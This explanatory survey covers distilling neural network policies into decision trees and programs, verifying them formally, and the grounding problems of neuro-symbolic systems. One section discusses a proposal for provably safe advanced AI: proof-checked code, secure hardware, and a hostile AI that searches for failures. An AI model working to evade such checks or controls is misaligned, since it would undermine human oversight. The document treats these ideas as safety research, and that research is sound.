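The obvious method is to record the states the network visits, label each with the network's action, and fit a tree. But a single wrong action can take the tree into a state the network never visits, where the tree has no examples and is likely to make another mistake. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, cite a bound on the resulting loss. If the tree chooses the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states the network visits, and each of T steps can add at most 1 to the loss, the tree's total loss can exceed the network's by up to T²ε. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1 percent, the bound is 1,000, which is the maximum possible loss.

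VIPER deals with this by repeating four steps:

1. Let the latest tree play, and record the states it visits. (The network plays in the first round.)
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a sample from all the data, favouring states where a wrong action could be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample with CART.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the best tree. The weight of a state s in step 3 is

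weight(s) = V(s) − the minimum of Q(s, a) over all actions a

Here V(s) is the total reward the network would collect from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the total if it first took action a and then followed its own policy. A state where the worst action would lose 20 points therefore gets 20 times the weight of a state where the worst action would lose one point.

Both changes matter. On the video game Pong, Li and colleagues ran VIPER with small trees and only the states that the network visited. The tree scored −7.6, compared with a perfect 21 for standard VIPER. Bastani and colleagues tested the weights by comparing VIPER with DAGGER, an earlier algorithm that has the same loop but treats all states alike. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each score in Pong:

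| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

Li and colleagues point out that some of the states the tree visits in step 1 may never occur when the network plays, yet they still affect the tree's structure. That is useful when the tree replaces the network, but it makes the tree a worse description of what the network does in practice.

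### A policy that agrees with the network and earns nothing

Bastani and colleagues prove that agreement can rank two policies in the wrong order. Their example is a corridor whose length can vary. In one version, the positions run from −99 to 99, the player starts at 0, and the game lasts at most 300 steps. Going down at position −98 earns 300 points. Reaching position 99 earns slightly less, between 299 and 300. Position −99 is a dead end. The network plays perfectly, so it walks left to −98 and goes down. Two very simple policies compare with it as follows:

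| Policy | Agreement with the network on the positions it visits | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 99% | 0 |
| Always go right | 1% | more than 299 |

The first policy makes one mistake, at −98, where it moves past the prize into the dead end. The second takes a different action from the network at every position except the last, but it earns almost the same reward.

The remedy is to measure each action by the reward it gives up, V(s) − Q(s, a). Bastani and colleagues prove that the sum of these losses over a game equals, on average, the difference between the network's reward and the policy's. Going left at −98 gives up all 300 points. Going right gives up less than one point at the end and nothing for most of the way, because there is still time to turn back.

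VIPER only approximates this measure, because its weights depend on the worst action available, not on the action the tree takes. In the corridor, trying an impossible move ends the game with nothing, so every position on the way to either end has the same weight of 300, and the weights would not help VIPER choose between the two policies. Li and colleagues' method gives each action its own penalty, so the tree can choose a minor mistake over a serious one. Versions of it scored highest in 15 of 18 comparisons on three simple control tasks, although Li and colleagues tested four versions against three other methods.

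### Checking a Pong player

The 769-node tree plays Atari Pong as well as the network it came from. Its inputs are seven numbers extracted from the screen, such as the position and velocity of the ball. Bastani and colleagues had no equations for how the game behaves, so they could not prove that the tree never loses. Instead, they checked its robustness, meaning how far the seven numbers can change before the tree's action changes. Each leaf covers a box of states, so robustness is the distance from the current state to the nearest box with a different action.

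This took less than three seconds for each of five random states. For a network, the solver Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and gave no answer for the fifth within an hour. The comparison is loose because this was a different network, trained separately for the test, and newer verifiers can handle much larger networks than Reluplex could. Larger trees also take longer to verify, and the 7,967-node tree needed 36 to 40 seconds per state.

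Robustness is also a weak property. A policy that always moves the paddle up is perfectly robust and loses every game.

### The losing start that tests missed

To prove that the player never loses, Bastani and colleagues wrote a simpler version of Pong with known equations. A ball bounces without friction in a box 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves a paddle 8 units wide along the bottom. The game ends if the paddle misses the ball. Their network survived all 250 steps in each of 50 test games. VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes that also played perfectly. If the tree was also tested on 50 games, the formula for clean samples supports only the claim that it loses less than about 6 percent of games.

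The proof only has to show that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the box, it returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again from the new position, without limit. The 40-step bound follows from an assumption that the ball always moves at least one unit up or down per step, so it needs at most 20 steps to fall and 20 to rise. The tree and the ball's motion are both linear within each of a finite number of regions, so the whole claim becomes one large combination of linear inequalities, and the solver Z3 can search for a start that violates it.

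Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle controlled by the extracted rules moves back and forth and can miss it. The network did not have this fault, so the extraction had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues add that the network may lose from other starting positions, which they had no way of finding.

They used the counterexample to devise two repairs. The first was to add a test at the top of the tree so that it picks a safer action in a region of states where it had been taking a clearly bad one. The second was to leave the tree unchanged and lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9. For each repair, Z3 proved in less than five seconds that the player never loses.

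The second repair changes the game rather than the tree, which can work because the proof is about both together. The proof would not cover a real ball that slows down through friction or moves more slowly than the proof assumes. A proof of this kind also does not cover the software that works out the ball's position from a camera image.

### Ten steps of pole balancing

Approximations limit the proof even more in cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. A tree with a single question earned the maximum score by keeping the pole up for 200 steps. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the pole never tilts too far. They used a linear approximation because the equations of motion are not linear, and they checked only the first ten steps from a nearly upright start because the requirement has no time limit. Z3 proved this limited version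 in 1.5 seconds.

The verification covers only ten of the 200 steps in a test game, so the evidence about the other 190 still comes from testing. The linear approximation is also accurate only while the pole is nearly upright, and a failure would happen outside that range.

Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove stability, meaning that the cart and pole settle into the target position. Neither the tree nor the network was stable. Both had perfect scores, but the score measures only whether the pole stays up. They had to extract a new tree from a different controller that had a stability guarantee. Using a closer approximation of the equations, they proved the new tree stable for a small range of starting states. An extracted tree is unlikely to have a property that the original controller lacks.

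### Mixtures of trees

*MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) combines several small trees with a gate that selects which tree to use. The gate compares weighted sums of the inputs, so its boundaries can slope without the many questions a tree would need to approximate them. Training alternates between fitting each tree to the examples the gate assigns to it and adjusting the gate to suit the trees.

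In one example, the best action depends on which side of a grid's diagonal the player is on. VIPER's tree grew from 9 nodes for a 5 × 5 grid to 21 for a 10 × 10 grid, while the mixture needed only 3 for every size. For cart-pole, the best mixture amounts to one rule:

```
if 2.18 × cart position + 7.22 × cart velocity
   + 20.64 × pole angle + 25.33 × pole angular velocity > -1
then push right, otherwise push left
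```

This rule agrees with the network more than 99 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the best VIPER tree. On a spacecraft-landing task, the best mixture scored over 260, the best VIPER tree about 215, and the network 191. A replacement can therefore outperform the network it copies, although picking the best of many trained models inflates the mixture and tree scores.

The solver took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds to verify mixtures of two trees on cart-pole, and up to 336 seconds for mixtures of eight. Vasic and colleagues used the same linear approximation and ten-step limit as Bastani and colleagues.

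### Policies written as programs

The replacement can also be a program. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for such a program, using a template from the user that restricts the program's form. The search starts with a program that imitates a trained network, then repeatedly tries similar programs and keeps the one whose actions are closest to the network's. As in VIPER, the comparison includes states that the program itself reaches. Without those states, the search failed to find, within 12 hours, a program that could complete a lap.

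Verma and colleagues tested the method on a car-racing simulator. Their template allowed programs that switch between standard feedback controllers, which correct an error according to its current size, its recent total and how fast it is changing. One of the resulting programs controls acceleration using only two of the car's 29 sensors. In words, it is:

```
if the car is almost exactly on the centre line, aim for an engine speed of 0.44
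otherwise aim for an engine speed of 0.40
```

The programs were slower than the networks. A lap took them 62 seconds instead of 54 on the easier training track, and 2 minutes 39 seconds instead of 1 minute 50 on the harder one. But the programs completed four tracks not used in training, and the networks crashed on all four.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs succeeded on new tracks because they drove slowly, and so trained new networks with half as much reward for speed. Thirteen of 30 networks learned to complete the easier training track. Of those, 76 percent completed one unseen track and 69 percent completed the other. Four of 15 learned the harder track, and all four completed both of its unseen tracks. Cautious driving therefore explains much of the programs'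 advantage, though most of the cautious networks never learned their training track.

Verma and colleagues proved modest properties. One is that if the engine speed has barely changed over the last few readings, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. Another is that the command stays between about −55 and 53, which they admit is not very useful because the simulator cuts off extreme commands anyway. Neither property implies that the car stays on the track. Proving that would require a model of the car and the track, like the equations for toy Pong.

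### Larger control tasks

Harder tasks need much larger trees. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 9,757 nodes that earned 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189. They did not report verifying it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) limited trees to 1,024 leaves. On most tasks, the trees did about as well as the networks, but they earned much less on half-cheetah and Walker2D, another simulated robot. The paper suggests that this was probably because of the limit on leaves.

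Li and colleagues compared trees with networks on two tasks with about 200 inputs each, a commercial fighting game and a driving simulator. Their best tree scored 195.2 in the fighting game, where the network scored 194.2, and 16.0 in the driving simulator, where the network scored 16.6. These differences are much smaller than the variation between games. The team examined which inputs the trees relied on but did not prove anything about the trees' behaviour.

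Researchers who plan to verify large trees may not use the most suitable measure of quality. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* fits its trees to 100,000 recorded decisions and scores them by plain agreement on another 20,000. The corridor example shows that a tree can score well on agreement and still fail at its task.

Large trees are also harder to repair. Adding one question fixed the 31-node Pong player, but Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic* that trained trees have many faults, which are difficult to fix by hand without hurting performance. They instead build a correct controller automatically and use the tree as an adviser. To do this, they set up a game between the controller and an opponent who controls the environment. The controller must meet a fixed requirement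 whatever the opponent does, and it earns a point each time it takes the action the tree suggests.

Their example is a taxi that collects passengers on a grid and must visit a petrol station every 30 steps, a requirement that was not part of the network's training. The resulting controller collected 122 passengers on average in 1,000 steps. Without the requirement, the tree collected 147 and the network 159, so the requirement reduced the tree's total by about a sixth.

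### Searching the tree for the network's faults

Even when a network performs too well to be replaced, a tree-based surrogate can help find its faults, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show. They used Z3 to search for sequences of events with a chosen feature, such as the taxi collecting a passenger who was not the closest. With a forest of five trees in place of the network, Z3 found each sequence in less than half a second on average. With the network itself, it could not find even a two-step sequence within 20 minutes. When they ran the network from the same starting points as the sequences found with the forest, it showed the same behaviour in 77 to 90 percent of cases.

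The search also found cases in which the taxi hit a wall or drove in a loop without collecting anyone, neither of which had appeared in many simulations. An unfaithful surrogate does little harm when the search finds a fault, because running the network shows whether the fault is real. But if the search finds no fault in the surrogate, the network may still have one. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest a compromise, a surrogate that lists several possible actions for each state and provably includes the one the network would choose. If every listed action is safe, the network is safe too. They left building such surrogates to future work.

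### A proposal for advanced AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose extracting and verifying the algorithms of advanced AI systems. They argue that the strength of neural networks lies in learning. Gradient descent can improve a network in many small steps, while a direct search for a good program has to choose among exponentially many candidates. Once training is over, the network loses this advantage, and ordinary code could do the same computation. Their plan has four steps:

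1. Discover the necessary algorithms and knowledge, usually by training a network.
2. Write a specification of what the code must and must not do.
3. Produce code that meets the specification.
4. Prove that it does.

For the third step, a language model could write the code directly, or a second AI with full access to the trained network could extract the code from it. MIPS did something similar on a tiny scale when it recovered a program for binary addition. Secure hardware would ensure that powerful computers run only code that comes with a valid proof.

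Tegmark and Omohundro insist on proof mainly because a hostile person or AI would search for failures. Random testing rarely finds a failure that occurs on one input in a billion, but an adversary needs to find it only once. Proofs are also much easier to check than to find, and Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker of only 300 lines. The AI that writes the code and the proof therefore does not have to be trustworthy, as long as the checker and the specification are correct.

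They go further and argue that proof is the only path to controllable AI. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof, so they conclude that a safety property without a proof must be violated in some case. This is right in principle for a fully specified machine with finitely many states, since one could check every state. But the shortest proof may be far too long to find or store, so failing to find one is weak evidence of a violation.

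The proposal also depends on extraction working at a much larger scale than it has so far. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance when code replaces a network. The trees for simulated robots lost performance when their size was limited, although general code can express far more than a tree. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues doubt that a whole language model has a short program. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI would make interpretability much faster. To measure progress, they proposed training networks on data generated by known, verified programs and then testing whether a tool could recover each program, or an equivalent one, from the network.

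Some critics doubt that such proofs are possible. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that any design with a provable long-term goal would need an infeasible amount of computation. Goertzel also warns that a proof about a real system assumes some theory of physics and may become irrelevant when physicists revise that theory. In practice, the proof's assumptions are more likely to be wrong about something ordinary, such as a worn part or a sensor that behaves differently from its description.

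Even with better proof-finding, people would still have to specify what to prove. In toy Pong, the requirement is a single sentence about a ball and a paddle. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) says that designing a set of checks that covers every risk is an open problem even for simple control tasks, and times its verifier on randomly generated checks instead. For a system that acts in the world, someone would have to define harm precisely enough for a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of this step, with help from AI. They suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state, for example that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

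## Comparing extracted rules with systems built symbolic from the start

The methods described so far start with a trained network and look for rules that match its behavior. A hybrid system, often called neuro-symbolic, contains rules from the start. In most designs, a neural part turns raw input, such as an image, into symbols, and a symbolic part derives an answer from them. If both parts run whenever the system is used, the rules help produce every decision, so their fidelity doesn't need to be tested.

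*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews the advantages that neuro-symbolic hybrids are supposed to have over ordinary networks: their answers comply with given rules, people can follow how they reach those answers, and their parts can be reused in other tasks. A hybrid's design can guarantee compliance, but the other two advantages also depend on grounding, the link between a symbol in a rule and the thing in the input that it is supposed to name.

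### Four designs and what they guarantee

DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, lets a logic program work with a network's uncertain predictions. In the standard test, the input is a pair of handwritten digits, the network gives a probability for each possible reading of each digit, and the program adds the readings. Suppose the first digit is a 3 with probability 0.9 and an 8 with probability 0.1, and the second is a 4 with probability 0.8 and a 9 with probability 0.2:

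```
3 + 4 = 7     0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
3 + 9 = 12    0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
8 + 4 = 12    0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08
8 + 9 = 17    0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
```

The sum 12 gets a probability of 0.26, because two pairs of readings lead to it. In general, an answer's probability is the total probability of all the symbol combinations from which the rules derive it, so an answer that the rules exclude gets exactly zero. This calculation is differentiable, so the network can learn by gradient descent from the sums alone, without labels for the individual digits. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of symbols (21 yes-or-no symbols have about two million), so DeepProbLog first compiles the rules into a more compact form.

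An output layer can guarantee that an answer never violates a constraint. Suppose a driving network gives "stop" a probability of 0.6 and "move forward" an independent probability of 0.5, so that both together have a probability of 0.3. The layer sets this to zero and divides the probabilities of the other three combinations by 0.7 so that they add up to 1. The system then cannot issue both commands, whatever the image shows. Some hybrids, such as those trained with the semantic loss, penalise violations only during training, so they can still break a constraint on new inputs.

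A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts, such as "red light", and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. In principle, a person can see which concepts led to an answer and correct any wrong ones, and the answer should then change accordingly.

A shield monitors a network that chooses actions and replaces any action that would break a safety requirement. To identify unsafe actions, it needs a model of how the environment responds. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that a shielded system has to run the network at every step, which is a drawback on small devices. They used an extracted tree to guide the construction of their own controller, which runs without the network.

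All four guarantees apply to symbols, so a constraint about the outside world holds there only if its symbols describe that world correctly. If the rule is "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", a symbolic layer can ensure that the car stops whenever the network detects a pedestrian, but not that the network detects every pedestrian. A shield that receives the wrong position for the car will block the wrong actions. The constraint against stopping and moving forward at once is more reliable because both symbols are commands that the system issues.

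### Four sums with six solutions

It is tempting to think that a network trained together with correct rules must learn the right symbols. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, give a counterexample based on adding digits. The training data contain images of only four sums:

```
0 + 6 = 6
4 + 6 = 10
2 + 8 = 10
4 + 8 = 12
```

A network that reads 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 as 5, 6 as 5 and 8 as 7 still gets four sums right: it computes 0 + 6 as 1 + 5, 4 + 6 as 5 + 5, 2 + 8 as 3 + 7, and 4 + 8 as 5 + 7. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which a system gives correct answers that comply with the rules although its symbols have the wrong meaning.

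There are others. If the network reads 6 as t, the first sum forces it to read 0 as 6 − t, and the second forces it to read 4 as 10 − t. The fourth sum then makes 8 come out as 2 + t, and the third makes 2 come out as 8 − t. All five readings lie between 0 and 9 when t is between 1 and 6, so six solutions fit the data perfectly:

| 0 read as | 2 read as | 4 read as | 6 read as | 8 read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
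| 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

Only the first row is correct. In each of the other rows, the readings of 0, 2 and 4 are too high, and those of 6 and 8 are too low by the same amount. Every training sum pairs a digit from one group with a digit from the other, so the errors cancel. More images of these four sums, or images of 0 + 8, would not help. A single example of 0 + 2 = 2 would rule out all five shortcuts, because both errors would go in the same direction.

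In experiments, the networks often learned the last row. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues suggest this is because a handwritten 4 looks like a 9, and once the network reads 4 as 9, the sums determine the rest. They then trained the system on sums of odd digits and tested it on new combinations, such as an odd digit plus an even one. Without labels for individual digits, accuracy was only about 10 percent, although the rule for addition was correct throughout.

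The consequences can be more serious than a wrong sum. A network trained with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" can mistake pedestrians for red lights and still give the right command in every training scene. Suppose someone reuses this network in an ambulance and adds a rule that in an emergency the vehicle may proceed if there are no pedestrians. When a pedestrian is in the road, the network classifies them as a red light, and the rules tell the ambulance to drive on.

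### How common shortcuts are

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, measured how often shortcuts occur when the training data include every possible combination. One task was to add two handwritten digits. The other was to decide whether an odd number of three bits are 1. For each of three hybrid methods, they collected 30 trained models that fitted the answers almost perfectly, and checked how many had learned a shortcut:

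| Method | Three bits | Two digits | Either task, with each symbol read separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 100% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Semantic loss | 100% | 82.9% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In the first two columns, one network processed the whole input at once, so it could, for example, swap the two digits without changing their sum. Using the same network to read each symbol separately prevents this. It also means that some training examples can determine how a digit must be read. Two images of the digit 7 add up to 14, so if both get the same reading, that reading must be 7.

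Reading each input separately works less well when the rule is more ambiguous or the data are incomplete. If the task is to say whether two bits differ, a network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still always answer correctly. In another experiment, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues again had networks read each digit separately, and trained them on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. F1 scores were between 85 and 99 percent for the sums, depending on the method, but below 1 percent for the digits.

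Their most realistic test used scenes from real driving. DeepProbLog had to choose among four actions, using 21 concepts and rules that guaranteed, for example, that it would never stop and move forward at once. These are F1 scores on new scenes:

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| Plus a penalty for using few concept values | 72.1% | 48.1% |
| Plus concept labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |
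| Concept labels only, with rules added afterwards | 64.8% | 60.3% |

The system complied with its rules in every case. Without concept labels, it chose actions slightly better but recognised concepts much worse, scoring 39.4 percent. That score looks less bad given that the system reached only about 60 percent with concept labels, some of which were poor. Many scenes, for example, lacked the labels needed to justify a left turn.

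More data of the same kind cannot solve the problem in general. The survey by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues describes a theorem that, when several combinations of symbols lead to the same answer, a flexible enough network can predict every answer perfectly while its error on the concepts is arbitrarily large. There are even more shortcuts when the system also has to learn the rules, because wrong symbols and wrong rules can compensate for each other. Even if such a system learns accurate concepts, it may not find the correct rules.

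### Concept leakage

Concept bottleneck models usually learn from concept labels, which makes shortcuts less likely. But a concept can be accurate and still carry information that its name does not suggest. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. Training rewards the model for getting this information to its final layer by any available route.

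One route is the exact value of a concept. Suppose the model gives "high grade" these values:

| | Cancer has spread | Cancer has not spread |
|---|---|---|
| High grade | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Low grade | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If values above 0.5 count as "yes", the concept is 100 percent accurate. But the value also encodes whether the cancer has spread, and the final layer can use that information. A doctor who sees only "high grade" does not know the real basis of the recommendation. Changing the value to correct the grade could also erase or alter the information about spread and affect the recommendation unpredictably.

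Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing how much the predicted concept and the true concept reveal about the answer:

leakage = max(0, I(predicted concept, answer) − I(true concept, answer)) / H(answer)

Here H is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces it. If two independent concepts are each true half the time, and the answer is "yes" when at least one is true, knowing the true value of one concept removes 38 percent of the uncertainty about the answer. A predicted concept that fully revealed the answer would remove 100 percent, so its leakage would be the difference, 0.62. When Parisini and colleagues trained models on such a task with very little weight on concept accuracy, the predicted values of the first concept came to resemble the answer more than the concept itself.

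*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage of 0.05 for a standard concept bottleneck and about 0.1 for two more elaborate designs, each measured on a single training run. A fourth design, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, which defeats the purpose of a concept bottleneck. A user would therefore need to measure how well the concepts account for ECBM's answers, just as with rules extracted to explain a network.

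A concept predictor that is trained separately from the final layer and passes it only "yes" or "no" prevents leakage by definition, but this can make the answers worse because the final layer loses information it was using. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs and found that those with graded values leaked more, while those with yes-or-no values often did worse at the task and were harder to train. It also found that models with accurate concepts and answers often based a concept on the wrong part of the image, so accuracy alone cannot show that a concept is well grounded.

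Another test for leakage is to give the final layer only concepts that should be irrelevant and measure how well it still predicts the answer. As an illustration of what this test might uncover, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that identifies men partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

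### Attempts to fix the symbols

The most direct remedy for shortcuts is to label some concepts. In the example with four sums, labelling a single digit is enough, because the sums then determine the other four. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues found that labels for 1 percent of the training data, about 30 examples per task, greatly improved both the concepts and the accuracy on new combinations. Their method also had to preserve the concepts when the system moved on to a new task, because later training otherwise corrupted them. In harder cases, a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations and still misread the others, so ruling out every shortcut may require labels for every combination.

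*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces the labelling needed by giving the network a few typical examples of each concept and classifying new inputs by their similarity to these examples. For this to work, inputs that share a concept must lie close together in the network's internal representation, which is more plausible for digits than for crowded street scenes.

Training on a second task can also help. The sum and product of two numbers determine the numbers, though not their order, so a network that has to get both right has far fewer ways to misidentify the digits and still answer correctly. In tests by Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, the F1 score for digits was zero after training on sums alone, between 38 and 78 percent after training on products alone, and above 98 percent after training on both.

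An expert can sometimes add a rule that exposes a network's mistakes. If the driving rules state that a light is never red and green at once, a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will break that rule whenever a pedestrian appears beside a green light. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) tests a similar idea with digits, adding sums such as 0 + 2 = 2 one at a time to eliminate wrong readings. The added sums change which examples are covered, since nobody can make the rule of addition itself stricter.

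Some methods need no extra labels but are less reliable. One trains the network to reconstruct each image from its symbols, which penalises it for giving different digits the same reading. In the table of six solutions, this would eliminate the four middle rows, each of which merges at least two digits. It would not eliminate the last row, the shortcut that networks often learn. However, that row still gives every digit its own reading, so a person with a few labelled images could correct it by renaming the readings, which would not work for the middle rows.

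When Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tried the methods on the 16 pairs of digits, none worked well alone. The table shows F1 scores for the digits:

| Addition to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Penalty for using few concept values | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Some concept labels | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| The penalty and some concept labels | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |
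| All three | 96.2% | 47.2% | 98.5% |

The semantic loss benefited least, probably because its extra neural layer for predicting the sums leaves more freedom in how it uses the symbols. The August 2026 version of the survey by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues lists four remedies with results on the driving data, including concept labels and typical examples. None of the four removed all shortcuts on that data.

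Designers can also look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies how to decide whether a set of constraints allows any, and how much computation this takes. The survey describes a tool called countrss that estimates how many there are. From such a check, a designer can learn that the training data need another kind of example. If shortcuts remain, designers can use a method called BEARS, which trains several networks and encourages them to find different solutions. Symbols on which the networks disagree are suspect. For the four sums in the table above, the six solutions disagree about every digit, so a user would know not to trust any of the digits.

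### Rudin's argument and the replies

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should rest on models that are interpretable by design, rather than on black boxes with explanations added afterwards. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. An imperfect explanation is wrong in some cases, and a user who cannot tell which cases has no good reason to trust the explanation or the black box. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least for data whose features are already meaningful.

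Wood-Doughty and colleagues reply that users can measure how faithful an explanation is and decide whether that is enough for their purpose. For an important prediction, they can also check whether the surrogate and the network agree on that case. This check is sensible but answers only part of the objection, because two models can give the same answer for different reasons. It also does not establish that a property of the surrogate holds for the network.

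Another reply is that extracting a readable model from a trained network may be the best way to get one. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees learned from the original labels, and Wood-Doughty and colleagues' distilled linear models did better than directly trained ones on some measures. This reply is compatible with most of Rudin's argument. If a hospital uses the distilled model and discards the network, its decisions come from a readable model, so the objection to explaining a black box no longer applies.

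Whether a tree needs to be extracted from a network, rather than trained directly, depends on the task and the training methods available. In 2020, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues defended extraction by arguing that attempts to train trees directly by reinforcement learning had run into inherent limitations. One difficulty is that a tree's output changes abruptly when an input crosses a threshold, so small adjustments give gradient descent no useful signal. SYMPOL, presented by Marton and colleagues in 2025, addresses this by using approximate gradients to train an ordinary decision tree directly on the rewards. On a set of standard control tasks, it outperformed other ways of obtaining trees, including distillation from a network. Direct training also avoids the loss of performance that can occur when a network's policy is converted into a small tree. The tasks were fairly small, so the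 result weakens the case for distillation but does not show that direct training will work on larger ones.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen applied the same idea to transformers in 2023 with Transformer Programs. They restricted the architecture so that each component reads and writes discrete variables, trained it by gradient descent, and then converted it automatically into a readable program. On tasks such as sorting, recognising balanced brackets and finding names in text, the programs did about as well as standard transformers of similar size. Because the restricted model corresponds directly to the program, the method doesn't need the pruning or faithfulness threshold that Huang and colleagues used to decompile ordinary transformers. However, it cannot explain a transformer that has already been trained without these restrictions.

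### What runs and what a proof covers

The three ways of using rules lead to different guarantees:

| Case | What runs | What a proof can show | Premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network in use, rules as explanation | The network | A property of the network, either directly or by way of the rules | If by way of the rules, the two provably agree on every relevant input |
| Extracted rules in use | The rules | A property of the rules, or of the rules and their environment together | The inputs are measured correctly, and any model of the environment is accurate |
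| Hybrid in use | A network that supplies symbols, and rules that use them | The answer follows from the symbols and satisfies the constraints | For claims about the world, the symbols mean what the rules assume |

All three cases also assume that someone has chosen the right property to prove. The first case needs the rules to agree with the network, and the third needs the symbols to match the world. In both, a system can score well on familiar data and fail when features that used to occur together no longer do. But a solver can sometimes prove that rules and a network agree, because both are mathematical functions. Proving that a network recognises every pedestrian would require a precise definition of which images contain one, and no such definition exists.

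These examples suggest that guarantees depend on whether the rules run in the finished system, not on whether they were built in from the start or extracted afterwards. The semantic loss uses rules from the start of training, but it cannot guarantee that the finished network obeys them, because the rules no longer run. A shield can be added to a network that is already trained, and it still blocks unsafe actions. The proof that VIPER's repaired Pong player never loses used only the extracted tree and the equations for the ball and paddle, so it would have been identical if the same tree had come from SYMPOL or a human programmer.

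Whether a system's rules are built in or learned affects how well it learns. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues compared DeepProbLog, which has the rules of addition built in, with a concept bottleneck model that had to learn them. Both were about 96 percent accurate when trained on all the sums at once. When the sums arrived in nine stages, and both systems used the same technique to retain earlier ones, DeepProbLog ended with an accuracy of 68 percent and the bottleneck model with 19 percent. Only the bottleneck model had digit labels, for a tenth of the data. DeepProbLog did better partly because later training can overwrite a learned rule for addition but not a built-in one. The data in this experiment also allowed no shortcuts, so training with the rules could lead the network to the right digits.

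The comparison also depends on the kind of input. When the inputs are named quantities, such as age or blood pressure, an extracted or directly trained tree can refer to them without a neural part, and its grounding is as good as the measurements. Images don't come with named quantities like these. Rules about single pixels are perfectly grounded but mean little to a person. A rule about pedestrians is easy to read, but it relies on a network to find them. Extraction could help to check that network. Someone could query it with scenes in which pedestrians and red lights appear separately, and fit a small tree to its outputs. If the tree showed that the "red light" output also responds to pedestrians, the designer would have found the shortcut before the system was installed in an ambulance.
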